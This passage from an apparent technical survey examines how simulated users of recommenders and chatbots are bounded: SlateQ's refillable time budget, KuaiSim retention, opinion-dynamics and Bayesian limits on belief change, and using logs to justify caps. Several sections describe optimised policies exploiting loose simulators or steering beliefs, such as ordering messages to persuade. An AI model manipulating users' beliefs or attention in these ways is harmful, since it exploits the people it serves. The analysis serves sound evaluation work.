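KuaiSim has a separate module for this. After a session ends, it computes the probability that the viewer returns the next day as

$$p_{ret} = b_u + \lambda_1 r + \lambda_2 b,$$

where $b_u$ reflects how active this viewer usually is, $r$ is the immediate reward from the recommendations and $b$ is a baseline for all viewers. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count. Better recommendations therefore bring the viewer back sooner. The simulator draws the gap from a geometric distribution, as if the viewer decided each morning with the same probability whether to return.

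Zhao and colleagues capped the gap at ten days because almost no requests in their data came after a longer absence. This bound has a clear basis in behaviour, unlike the settings for patience. They also tuned the baseline $b$ to match the return times in the data. But the gap is a whole number of days and at least one, so the simulator cannot represent a viewer who comes back after ten minutes.

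Researchers already train policies to shorten the gap before users return. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) used KuaiSim's retention environment to compare methods designed to bring users back. The simulator's code page, *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, lists results for three earlier methods. The average gap was 3.573 days with the cross-entropy method, a simple search procedure, and 3.481 days with RLUR, a reinforcement-learning method designed for long-term engagement. The share of users who came back was 0.572 with the cross-entropy method and 0.607 with RLUR.

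A 2.6% shorter gap between sessions is a modest change, and it comes from simulated users whose eagerness to return depends on a formula. But a policy that scores well on this measure could increase total use while passing any test of session length. To limit total use in the simulation, a developer has to add up the minutes across sessions and set a daily or weekly cap, supported by separate evidence from logs that follow the same people over time.

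### SlateQ's refillable time budget

The best-known attention budget comes from Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They were developing SlateQ, a learning method for recommenders that show several items at once. They needed a simulated user for whom good recommendations would have later benefits, and a user whose session always ended after the same number of items would not have met that requirement.

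Each simulated user starts with a budget of 200 units of time, which the recommender cannot see. At every step the recommender picks three documents, such as articles or videos, from ten candidates. If the user opens one, it takes 4 units. If the user ignores all three, the budget falls by 0.5. A satisfying document then returns part of its cost as a bonus

$$b = \frac{0.9}{3.4} \times 4 \times S$$

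where $S$ is the user's satisfaction. The session ends when the budget reaches zero.

Because of the bonus, good documents use little of the user's attention budget. The table assumes that every document in a session gives the same satisfaction and that the user never ignores a recommendation.

| Satisfaction $S$ | Net cost per document | Documents in a session | Viewing time (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
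| −3 | 7.18 | 28 | 111 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 68 | 272 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 106 | 425 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 243 | 971 |
| 3.4 | 0.40 | 500 | 2,000 |

A user with a budget of 200 units can therefore spend 2,000 units viewing. The budget limits net spending, meaning the time used minus the time returned. If the user opens $n$ documents and ignores $k$ recommendations, total viewing time is about

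$$4n = 200 + (b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n) - 0.5k$$

and nothing in the model limits the sum of the bonuses.

High values of $S$ can occur in the setting Ie and colleagues chose, where satisfaction depends only on a document's quality and not on the user's interest in its topic. Of the 20 topics, 14 have average qualities spread evenly between −3 and 0, and the other six have averages between 0 and 3. The quality of individual documents is normally distributed around their topic's average. A steady supply from the best topic would give an average $S$ of about 3, and an especially good document could reach 3.4. The constants in the formula suggest that Ie and colleagues had 3.4 in mind as a practical maximum, since the bonus is then exactly 90% of the document's length.

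Above a quality of 3.78, the bonus would exceed the document's length, and each such document would lengthen the session. Ie and colleagues state that the bonus must be smaller than the document's length, but the formula doesn't enforce this, and a normal distribution has no upper limit. An implementation has to cap the quality or the bonus to keep the session finite.

In the model, session length is most sensitive to satisfaction when satisfaction is already high, which is where a successful policy would leave users. Raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 adds 72 units of viewing, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 546. Small errors in the refill also have large effects. If excellent documents returned 80% of the budget they use instead of 90%, a session at $S = 3.4$ would last 1,000 units instead of 2,000. Before trusting either session length, a developer would need very precise evidence about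 how refreshing a good video is.

The deduction for ignored recommendations is also lenient. At 0.5 units per set of three documents, a user could reject 400 sets before leaving, and few people would look through 1,200 suggestions without opening one.

The policies that Ie and colleagues trained did not come close to the long sessions in the table. They evaluated each policy on 5,000 simulated users. The average return was 159.2 for random recommendations, 166.3 for a myopic policy, which optimizes only for the immediate response, and 174.6 for the best policy trained for long-term value. All three are below 200, the result for documents with a satisfaction of zero.

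The average quality of the documents explains this. It was −0.59 for the random policy, −0.54 for the myopic one and −0.31 for the best. At a quality of −0.31 the bonus is negative, so each document uses about 4.32 units of the budget, which allows about 185 units of viewing. Ignored recommendations could account for the remaining difference if the return counts viewing time. On average, then, the refill reduced the budget. These results do not show whether the budget would restrain a policy that kept finding excellent documents. Such a policy might exist on a platform with a large catalogue, but here the policies chose from only ten candidates at a time.

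Ie and colleagues also ran a second test with a different user model. The policies had been trained on the assumption that users compare all three documents at once, but in this test users read down the list and often stopped before the end. The best policy's gain over random recommendations fell from 9.7% to 4.8%. One learning method lost its small advantage over another because, as Ie and colleagues explain, it had exploited the incorrect model of choice during training. Both tests used the same time budget, so the budget did not prevent that error.

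Ie and colleagues give no data to support the numbers in the budget or the rule by which viewing changes a user's interests, and they call the environment "simplified and stylized". This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare learning algorithms, but the 200 units and 90% refill should not serve as facts about people in a test of whether a recommender keeps users too long.

Ie and colleagues also tested their method on real people, in a three-week experiment on YouTube. Users who received its recommendations had more engagement time per session than users of the existing system, which optimised for immediate engagement, though the increase is shown only in a graph. The experiment confirms that a recommender trained for long-term value can lengthen real sessions, but it does not show whether viewers have anything like a budget that good videos refill. Because the recommender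 affected session length, a session cap taken from the old system's logs describes how people behaved with that system.

A developer can keep the refill and still limit viewing by adding a session cap on gross time. With a cap of 400 units, for example, the budget would end sessions in which average satisfaction stays below about 1.9, and the cap would end those with higher satisfaction. The developer would then need data on long sessions to justify the choice of 400, but the exact size of the refill would matter much less.

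### Budgets without a refill

Chakrabarty and Pal (2025), in *Time-Constrained Recommendations*, use a simpler budget. Their simulated shopper has a limited number of seconds to look through a list of products, and each product takes some time to assess. Satisfaction doesn't return any of it. If $u$ is the budget, $c_i$ the time that product $i$ takes and $\beta_i$ its expected value to the recommender, the problem is to choose a set of products $A$ that solves

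$$\max_A \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i \in A} c_i \le u.$$

This is the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs the most valuable items that fit in a bag.

The budget changes which products are worth showing. Suppose a shopper has 60 seconds. One product takes the full 60 seconds to assess and has a 50% chance of a click. Six simpler products each take 10 seconds and have a 15% chance of a click, which gives a 62% chance of at least one click. A policy that ranks products by relevance alone would show the first product, while one that accounts for the budget would show the six. A real shopper may prefer one good suggestion to six mediocre ones, but a reward that counts clicks doesn't measure that preference.

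As printed, however, the model subtracts the time for a product, $c_i$, only if the shopper clicks on it. This conflicts with Chakrabarty and Pal's definition of $c_i$ as the time spent assessing a product before deciding whether to click. Under the printed rule, a shopper with 100 seconds could examine all 30 products in a list, click on none, and still have 100 seconds left. A policy could therefore fill the list with poor suggestions without using any of the time budget. Subtracting $c_i$ for every product examined would make the model match the definition.

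Chakrabarty and Pal used 8,000 interactions from 150 Alibaba users to train the part of the simulator that scores relevance, but they simulated the times and budgets. Each product takes a random time between 0 and 100 seconds, and the budget comes from a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail. They suggest that a platform could infer real budgets from scrolling speed, past behaviour and when people give up. They list as a limitation that satisfaction is not linked to the budget.

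The results are preliminary. With one of the two learning methods, giving more weight to future rewards increased the number of products that fitted within the budget, but clicks did not change significantly overall. A comparison of two of the weights did find a significant increase in clicks for small and medium budgets. The other method fitted many more products into the budget without a matching rise in clicks. A policy can use more of a time budget without serving the shopper any better, so a developer should not treat a full budget as a sign of satisfaction.

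The patience budget that Zhang and colleagues use for conversations also cannot be refilled, so it limits the total number of questions. In SlateQ, session length depends on how pleasing the content is. Which version is more realistic is an empirical question. A helpful answer may well make a person more willing to continue, but someone who has to catch a train in ten minutes has the same deadline however good the conversation is. A developer could model both with a refillable stock of patience and a separate fixed deadline.

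Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, build the restraint into the recommender, which has two modules. PutIn earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. PutOut earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use, a penalty that acts as a soft protective limit.

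Their simulated user has no session cap. It chooses between healthy activities, waiting and social media by combining two estimates of value,

$$Q = \beta\, Q_{plan} + (1-\beta)\, Q_{habit}.$$

The first estimate comes from thinking ahead and the second from past rewards, so a low $\beta$ describes a person who acts mainly out of habit. Short use can turn into prolonged use (with a probability of 50% in one example), which leads to unpleasant after-effects. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps.

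With a recommender made of two PutIn modules, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into addictive behaviour. Combining PutIn with PutOut reduced this, but many users eventually left the platform. Slowing PutIn's learning helped, as did having both modules learn from every interaction. Livella and colleagues give no figures for these results, and the users are entirely synthetic, so the study shows that the design can work in principle but provides little evidence of how large the benefit would be.

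A tight session cap on the simulated users would have spoiled this experiment, because they would have left before there was any prolonged use for PutOut to discourage.

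## Limits on how fast a simulated belief can move

A session cap does not limit how much a simulated user's opinions change during a session. A simulated voter could switch parties in a two-minute conversation without exceeding the time limit. To prevent this, a developer can cap the size of each change, make the simulated user ignore messages far from their current view, or require them to weigh evidence as a rational person would. In the formulas below, a belief $b$ is the probability that the user assigns to a claim.

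### A cap on each step

The simplest update cap is a step cap, a number $d$ that no single change may exceed:

$$|b_{t+1} - b_t| \le d.$$

The same cap is much looser for some beliefs than for others when the change is measured in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. With $d = 0.1$, a user can go from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5, or from 1% to 11%, which multiplies them by about 12. Someone who gives a conspiracy theory a 1% chance would need strong evidence to raise that to 11%, yet the cap allows it after one message. A developer can avoid this by capping the change in the odds instead. If a message can at most triple the odds, a belief of 50% can rise to 75%, but a belief of 1% can rise only to 2.9%.

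Ie and colleagues gave their simulated users a step limit as well as a time budget, though it applies to interests. A user's interest $I$ in a topic runs from −1 (completely uninterested) to 1 (fully interested), and it changes whenever the user reads a document on that topic. The size of the change is

$$y\,(1-|I|)\,|I|, \quad \text{with } y = 0.3.$$

It is largest at $|I| = 0.5$, where it equals 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, and falls to 0.027 at $|I| = 0.1$ and $|I| = 0.9$.

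This formula doesn't match the accompanying text, where Ie and colleagues describe $y$ as the fraction of the remaining distance to the extreme and explain that neutral interests change more than entrenched ones. Under that description, the size of the change would be $y(1-|I|)$, which is 0.3 for a neutral user. The printed formula has an extra factor of $|I|$, so an interest of zero never moves. An interest also can't change sign, because each change is smaller than 30% of the interest. A user who slightly dislikes a topic at first may come to dislike it less, but will never come to like it, however many excellent documents they see.

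The sign is also wrong for positive interests. The text says that positive interests tend to become more positive and negative ones more negative. But the printed change is $\Delta = -y(1-|I|)I$, and the interest becomes $I + \Delta$ with probability $(1+I)/2$ and $I - \Delta$ otherwise. An interest of 0.5 therefore has a 75% chance of falling to 0.425 and a 25% chance of rising to 0.575. An interest of −0.5 behaves as described, with a 75% chance of falling to −0.575. Users in a simulator that copied the printed formula would on average lose interest in whatever they read. Using the absolute value of $\Delta$ corrects this and leaves the maximum change at 0.075, but a developer who implemented the written description instead of the formula would get a maximum four times as large.

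### Ignoring distant messages

A step cap applies in the same way to every message, but people may also dismiss a claim because it is too far from what they already think. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, studied groups whose members repeatedly average their opinions but count only those close to their own. If person $i$ has opinion $x_i$ and a confidence level $\varepsilon$, the people who count are

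$$N_i = \{\,j : |x_i - x_j| \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

a set that always includes $i$. The new opinion is the plain average over that set:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} x_j(t).$$

A simulated user who reads one message at a time moves halfway towards it, but only if the message is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's current belief. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a message at 0.5 moves a user from 0.3 to 0.4, while a message at 0.51 has no effect. The largest step from one message is therefore $\varepsilon/2$. Several messages at once can move the user further, though always by less than $\varepsilon$. Four messages at 0.5 would move this user from 0.3 to 0.46.

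The sudden loss of influence at $\varepsilon$ makes the model hard to analyse. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) examines how one strategic speaker can best steer such a group, and finds the problem extremely difficult even with very few people.

DeGroot averaging, an older model, has no threshold. Each person gives every other person a fixed weight $a_{ij}$, the weights add up to 1, and

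$$x_i(t+1) = a_{i1}x_1(t) + a_{i2}x_2(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t).$$

Messages further from a user's current belief cause larger steps. If a user at 0.3 gives half the weight to a message at 1, the user moves to 0.65, whereas the bounded-confidence user would not have moved.

The two models also differ in the long run. If a chatbot always argues for the same view, a DeGroot user who gives it any fixed positive weight ends up in complete agreement with it, while a bounded-confidence user who starts more than $\varepsilon$ away from that view never changes their belief.

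Real people may listen less as a conversation goes on. Hegselmann and Krause analyse a two-person case that fits a chatbot and its user, where one person never listens and the other listens less each time. If the listener gives the speaker a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the listener still ends in full agreement. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the listener stops halfway. Shrinking weights therefore limit the total shift only if they shrink fast enough.

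A variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen limits the cumulative shift more directly, by tying people to their first opinion. For a user who hears a constant message $m$, it becomes

$$x(t+1) = g\,x(0) + (1-g)\left[(1-a)\,x(t) + a\,m\right],$$

where $g$ is the pull of the starting opinion and $a$ is the weight of the message. If $g$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.5, the user eventually moves two-thirds of the way to $m$ and stops there, no matter how often the chatbot repeats itself.

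### Bayesian limits

Neither model considers whether a message is good evidence. A Bayesian, someone who follows the rules of probability when learning, does. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{b_{t+1}}{1-b_{t+1}} = \log\frac{b_t}{1-b_t} + \log\frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{false})}.$$

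The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. If each message is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, each one adds 1.1 to the log-odds. The first message raises a belief from 50% to 75%, and the second raises it to 90%.

Bayes' rule doesn't cap the size of a change, since strong enough evidence can take a belief from 1% to 99% at once. It does limit what the user can expect. A Bayesian's average expected belief tomorrow equals their belief today:

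$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t] = b_t.$$

This is the martingale property. If someone expected to be more confident tomorrow, they would already have a reason to be more confident now.

From this property, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a limit on how much beliefs move. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes, $(b_{t+1}-b_t)^2$, and they measure uncertainty as $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero when the person is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. Over one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as

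$$(2b_t - 1)(b_t - b_{t+1}).$$

The person already knows the first factor at time $t$, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product also averages zero.

In one of their examples, a person starts at 50% and receives two signals, each of which is right three times out of four.

| Signals | Probability | Belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, for | 5/16 | 50% → 75% → 90% | 0.085 | 0.16 |
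| For, against | 3/16 | 50% → 75% → 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Against, for | 3/16 | 50% → 25% → 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Against, against | 5/16 | 50% → 25% → 10% | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 50% → 50% → 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so expected movement can never exceed the starting uncertainty, however long the conversation. The limit is 0.25 for a user who starts at 50% and 0.09 for one who starts at 10%.

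This limit applies to average movement, not to each path. In the table, movement differs from the fall in uncertainty in every row except the average. A Bayesian who gives events a 5% chance will see one in twenty of them happen, and each time their belief will jump from 5% to 100%. That is a movement of 0.90, from a starting uncertainty below 0.05. Large movements can therefore happen, but their frequency is limited. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a Bayesian who starts at 50%, movement can exceed about 2.07 in at most 5% of cases.

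A developer therefore has to test the limit on many simulated users together, and the test can miss important failures. Suppose a policy moves every user from 50% to 75%. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625 for each user, so the users pass, but their average belief has risen by 25 points, which violates the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin point out this weakness, which a developer can remedy by also checking the average change. Small steps also add very little to movement because each change is squared. A climb from 10% to 90% has a movement of 0.64 in one jump but 0.008 in 80 equal steps.

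The limit is also much weaker for estimates of a quantity, such as a house price. Augenblick and Rabin show that if neither the possible range nor the variance is known, any sequence of estimates, however erratic, could be likely for some rational person. If a quantity must lie between 1 and 7 and the first estimate is 4, expected movement can be as high as (7 − 4) × (4 − 1), or 9.

### The user's assumptions about the source

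The martingale property describes the belief change a user expects, which depends on what the user assumes about the source. Suppose a user gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and thinks a chatbot is right three times out of four, but the chatbot has learned to call the claim true every time. Over five messages, the user's belief rises to 75%, 90%, 96%, 99% and then 99.6%. Each update is correct given the user's assumption, and before each message the user expects no change on average, but anyone who knew how the chatbot worked could have predicted every increase.

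Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test accepts beliefs that would be right for a different source. A developer can expose many such cases by adding the true outcome to the end of the record, but only for claims with a known answer. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on rules that generalise Bayes' rule, likewise notes that Bayesian beliefs settle on the truth in "correctly specified models".

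A policy's messages change during training, while the simulated user's assumptions about them may stay fixed. The martingale property restrains the policy only if the user interprets messages according to how the current policy chooses them. A developer could arrange this by estimating how often the policy sends each message when the claim is true and when it is false. If the policy always calls the claim true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the user's belief doesn't move. Such a user would be far harder to mislead than most people, who don't know how a chatbot was trained.

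### How people update

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested how people use evidence of known strength. The researchers told 500 participants that two possibilities were equally likely, then gave them signals of 16 different strengths. After a signal with accuracy $p$, a Bayesian would believe the favoured possibility with probability $p$. Participants changed their beliefs too little when the accuracy was two-thirds or more, and too much when it was below 60%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

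A curve fits both results. If $S$ is the strength of a signal in log-odds, people respond on average as if it were

$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}.$$

By this formula, people reach a belief of about 56% after a signal that is 55% accurate, 72% after one that is 75% accurate and 83% after one that is 90% accurate. They update too much when the signal's accuracy is below about 64% and too little when it is above that.

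Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that people update conservatively, meaning too little. In a 2019 survey of the experiments, Daniel Benjamin called such underreaction by far the dominant bias. According to Augenblick and colleagues, the survey lists over 500 experimental treatments with simple two-sided signals, and none used a signal less than 60% accurate. A policy that sends a stream of short posts or passing remarks will mostly supply the weak evidence that these experiments omitted.

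The same pattern appeared in the prices of sports bets and stock options, where people had real money at stake. The beliefs implied by those prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was only weakly informative, and tended to move too little near the end. In the version published in 2025, Augenblick and colleagues also report the pattern in a more naturalistic experiment.

Applying the curve separately to each message would probably overstate the total change in belief. Ten agreeing signals, each 51% accurate, should move a Bayesian from 50% to 60%. If people overreacted to each signal as the curve predicts and the effects added up, they would reach 68%. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that participants responded too little to the number of signals, so the true figure is probably lower.

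How far a belief moves also depends on the question asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when judging the underlying situation and overreacted when forecasting a future outcome. A limit based on how people judge whether a company is sound may therefore be too tight for a simulated investor who predicts next year's profits. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) develop a model in which complex settings make overreaction more likely, which is another reason to be careful about taking limits from simple laboratory tasks.

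Forgetting is another departure from Bayes' rule. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) analyses people who give too little weight to what they believed before. A simple way to simulate this is to multiply the old log-odds by a number $\alpha$ below 1 before adding the new evidence. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and messages that each triple the odds, a user who starts at 50% never gets past 90%, however many messages agree. A user who starts at 95% and receives one more message in favour drops to 93%, because the new evidence doesn't make up for what they forgot. *Base-Rate Neglect* describes both how beliefs follow the latest signals and how supportive evidence can weaken a belief.

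A strict Bayesian limit would therefore rule out much ordinary human behaviour. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters' predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. A developer could allow simulated users the same 20%, but that figure is an average for participants in a forecasting study and may be too low for someone scrolling through a feed. A ceiling on movement also fails to detect errors that produce too little movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's simplest case, these include underreaction and confirmation bias, while forgetting and overreaction produce too much.

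### The same messages under five rules

Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that a new bus route will be quicker than the old one. The user then receives four messages, with estimates of 60%, 100%, 100% and 0%. The DeGroot user moves halfway to each estimate. The capped user does the same but moves no more than 10 points per message, and the bounded-confidence user moves halfway only if the estimate is within 25 points of its current belief. The Bayesian triples the odds after each estimate above 50% and divides them by three after each one below 50%. The forgetful Bayesian does the same, but first halves its current log-odds.

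| Rule | Start | After 60% | After 100% | After 100% | After 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 40% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 44% |
| Step cap | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Bounded confidence | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bayesian | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% | 86% |
| Forgetful Bayesian | 40% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 46% |

The Bayesian user ends up the most convinced, because three of the four messages were in favour and the user trusts each equally. Bayesian updating is rational, but it doesn't keep the belief near its starting point. The limit on belief change here depends almost entirely on the likelihood ratio of 3, which the developer has to justify.

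If the messages arrive in the reverse order, the Bayesian user still ends at 86%, but the DeGroot user ends at 70% instead of 44%, and the forgetful Bayesian at 85% instead of 46%. A policy could exploit this by saving its most persuasive message for last. If real people give extra weight to the latest message, the tactic will work on them too, and a simulator without forgetting would not reveal it.

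The step cap does not vary with the strength of evidence, so a simulated user who checks the official timetable has the same limit as one who hears a rumour. The cap can reproduce conservative updating when evidence is strong, but it does not prevent overreaction to weak evidence. For example, a person who treats a 51% accurate signal as if it were 52% accurate moves two points instead of one, which is still far below a cap of ten.

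In a bounded-confidence model, a simulated user's response to a message depends on how far the message is from the user's current opinion rather than on how strong its evidence is, so the user may ignore a strong message altogether. In the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, people underreacted to strong signals but still moved further in response to them than to weak ones. These experiments are a weak test of the bounded-confidence assumption, however, because an abstract signal has no author to distrust and doesn't threaten anyone's politics. Persuasion experiments are needed to measure how far a real message moves people on a real issue.

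### Preferences

The martingale property places no limit on preferences, because a preference can't be mistaken in the way a belief can. Someone can reasonably say, "I don't enjoy opera yet, but I expect to after a few evenings," but it would be irrational to say the same about a belief. Some simulators use one number for both beliefs and preferences. In the tampering experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a user might click on more partisan articles because they have become convinced or because they have come to enjoy them, and a Bayesian limit would make sense only in the first case.

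For preferences, a developer can turn to psychology. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote formulas for three well-known effects. They represent a user's preference as a list of numbers $\pi_t$ and each item as a similar list $v_t$. The first effect is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(v_t - \pi_t).$$

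The preference moves a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards each item, exactly as in DeGroot averaging with a single source.

In one of the experiments they review, participants saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each exposure raised a proportion's rating by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. If every exposure added 0.2 points, a rating of 4 would reach the maximum after 15 exposures. If the first exposure adds 0.2 points and later ones add less, as in the formula, the rating after 15 exposures is about 5.9. The choice of formula therefore matters as much as the measured effect when a simulation runs longer than the experiment it is based on.

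The second effect, hedonic adaptation, is the tendency of enjoyment to return to a usual level. In the model, the preference drifts towards a fixed baseline $\bar{\pi}$:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(\bar{\pi} - \pi_t).$$

In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it.

The third, operant conditioning, moves preferences towards items that are better than expected and away from worse ones. The printed formula subtracts the new rating from the average of past ratings, which reverses the effect described in the text, so an implementation has to swap the two terms. In simulation, users with this rule cycled between growing enthusiasm and complete boredom. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that the formula may need to change.

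They prove that preferences stay within bounds under any mixture of the three effects, provided the rates add up to no more than 1. They criticise an earlier model as implausible by the same standard, because repeated recommendations in it make a user's interest in one kind of content grow without limit.

A policy can still move a bounded preference close to whatever item it keeps showing. Under mere exposure with $\gamma = 0.1$, showing the same item 20 times moves the user 88% of the way to it. Hedonic adaptation resists this only weakly at a rate of 0.01, and the user would eventually settle 91% of the way from the baseline to the item. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) also model preferences that move towards recommendations. They find that algorithms that favour what already works over trying other items can polarise users, even though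 the algorithms are designed for preferences that never change.

Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender that exploits mere exposure. It shows only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences have just moved, so it keeps pushing them the same way. It did worse than a standard recommender with users whose preferences never change, but with users who respond to exposure it achieved higher ratings and a greater variety of items. A developer would normally welcome both results. The preferences stayed within their proven bounds, but the recommender achieved the variety by changing what its users liked.

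## What behavioural data can justify

Suppose a developer has logs of 10,000 viewing sessions, finds that the longest lasted four hours, and makes four hours the session cap for simulated viewers. This step from data to bound relies on four premises:

1. The data measure the quantity that the bound limits.
2. The largest value in the data is close to the largest value possible.
3. People will respond to a newly optimised policy much as they responded to earlier systems.
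4. When the data give only an average effect, no individual moves much further than the average.

A session cap does not need the fourth premise, because logs record individual sessions, but an update cap usually does, because persuasion experiments mostly report averages.

### Measuring the bounded quantity

A phone left playing overnight and a viewer who stays up until seven in the morning produce the same entry in a viewing log, so a developer who deletes every such session to get a realistic cap will also delete some real behaviour.

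Beliefs are harder to measure than engagement. Persuasion experiments usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, but many simulators represent a belief as a probability. Someone who rates their agreement with a rent freeze at 70 has not given anything a 70% chance of being true, so a limit on one scale can't be applied directly to the other.

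Attitudes and actions can also respond differently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their studies of attitudes, a conversation with an AI system raised agreement with a policy by 13.9 points on average. In a separate study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. Although both measures run from 0 to 100, a 14-point cap on change based on the attitude studies would have ruled out the average increase in donations.

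Whether a cap applies to each message or to the whole conversation also matters. The conversations about policy had a median of six turns, so a developer who wants a cap per message might divide 13.9 points by six and get 2.3. That assumes each reply has the same effect. If the first reply produces most of the change, a cap of 2.3 points rules out a response that many participants had.

### The largest value on record

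If a log of 10,000 sessions contains none longer than four hours, how common could such sessions be? Let $p$ be the true share of sessions that last longer. The chance of finding none among $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the data leave open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no session in a log of 10,000 exceeds a given length, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that the proportion $p$ of all sessions exceeding it could be as high as 0.03%. On a platform with 100 million sessions, that would be 30,000 sessions. To bring the limit down to one session in 100 million, the developer would need a log of 300 million sessions with none over that length.

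The rule assumes independent sessions, but sessions by the same person are not independent. If the 10,000 sessions came from 500 people, the log is weak evidence about kinds of people who are absent from it. The share of users prone to very long sessions could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60,000 people on a platform with 10 million users.

The longest session in a log is easily exceeded, even without a worst-case calculation. If behaviour stays the same and sessions are independent, a new session has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being longer than all of the first 10,000. Among the next 100 million sessions, about 10,000 on average will be longer than that earlier maximum. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare large values, can extrapolate beyond the longest observed session, but its estimates depend heavily on the few longest sessions in the log.

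An optimised policy can also make a rare case much more common. Suppose 1% of sessions come from people who can't sleep, one kind of video keeps them watching for nine hours, and the old recommender showed it to them in 1% of their sessions. These nine-hour sessions then make up one session in 10,000, and a log of 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of containing none. If a new policy learns to recognise sleepless users and always shows them these videos, the rate rises to one session in 100. Over 100 million sessions, the number of nine-hour sessions rises from 10,000 to 1 million, although no one's susceptibility has changed.

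### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments used statistical models to compare policies. The models estimated relationships from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas argued that those relationships reflected decisions people had made while expecting the old policy. When the policy changes, expectations and decisions change too, and the relationships may no longer hold. For example, unemployment may have been lower in years when inflation was unexpectedly high. But if a government tries to keep unemployment low through permanent inflation, workers and firms will come to expect that inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

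Logs from an older recommender have the same weakness, because a new recommender can lengthen sessions. Ie and colleagues tested one on YouTube that did. If most viewers left within 40 minutes because the old recommender had run out of videos they liked, a better one might keep them for two hours.

This example is simpler than Lucas's, since the viewers follow the same rule as before and only the videos have improved. People may also change the rule: viewers who notice that an app keeps them up at night may set a timer or delete the app, and people who learn that a chatbot earns commission may stop trusting its advice. A bound based on old data can therefore be too loose as well as too tight.

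### Experiments and structural models

Economists have two main replies to Lucas, and both apply to simulated users. The first is to run a randomised experiment with the new policy, or at least with the kinds of action it will take. Random assignment ensures that any systematic difference between the groups comes from the policy. To justify a bound, the experiment also has to include the policy's most extreme actions and last long enough for people to react to them.

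A policy that chooses among ten messages at each of 20 turns can produce $10^{20}$ different sequences, and no experiment can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Testing the messages one at a time is feasible but misses tactics that depend on order, such as showing partisans opposing articles first so that they click more later.

The second reply is to use a structural model, which is meant to describe what stays the same when the policy changes. For a viewer, this might be how quickly they tire and how much they enjoy different topics. The developer estimates these quantities from old data and then calculates how the viewer would respond to a new sequence of videos.

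A structural model needs to include the right quantities, and it needs data that can distinguish their effects. If the old recommender always ran out of good videos after about 40 minutes, its logs cannot show whether viewers left because they were tired or because the videos got worse. If it had shown good videos after that point in some randomly chosen sessions, the logs could separate the two explanations. Structural models therefore often need some experimental data too.

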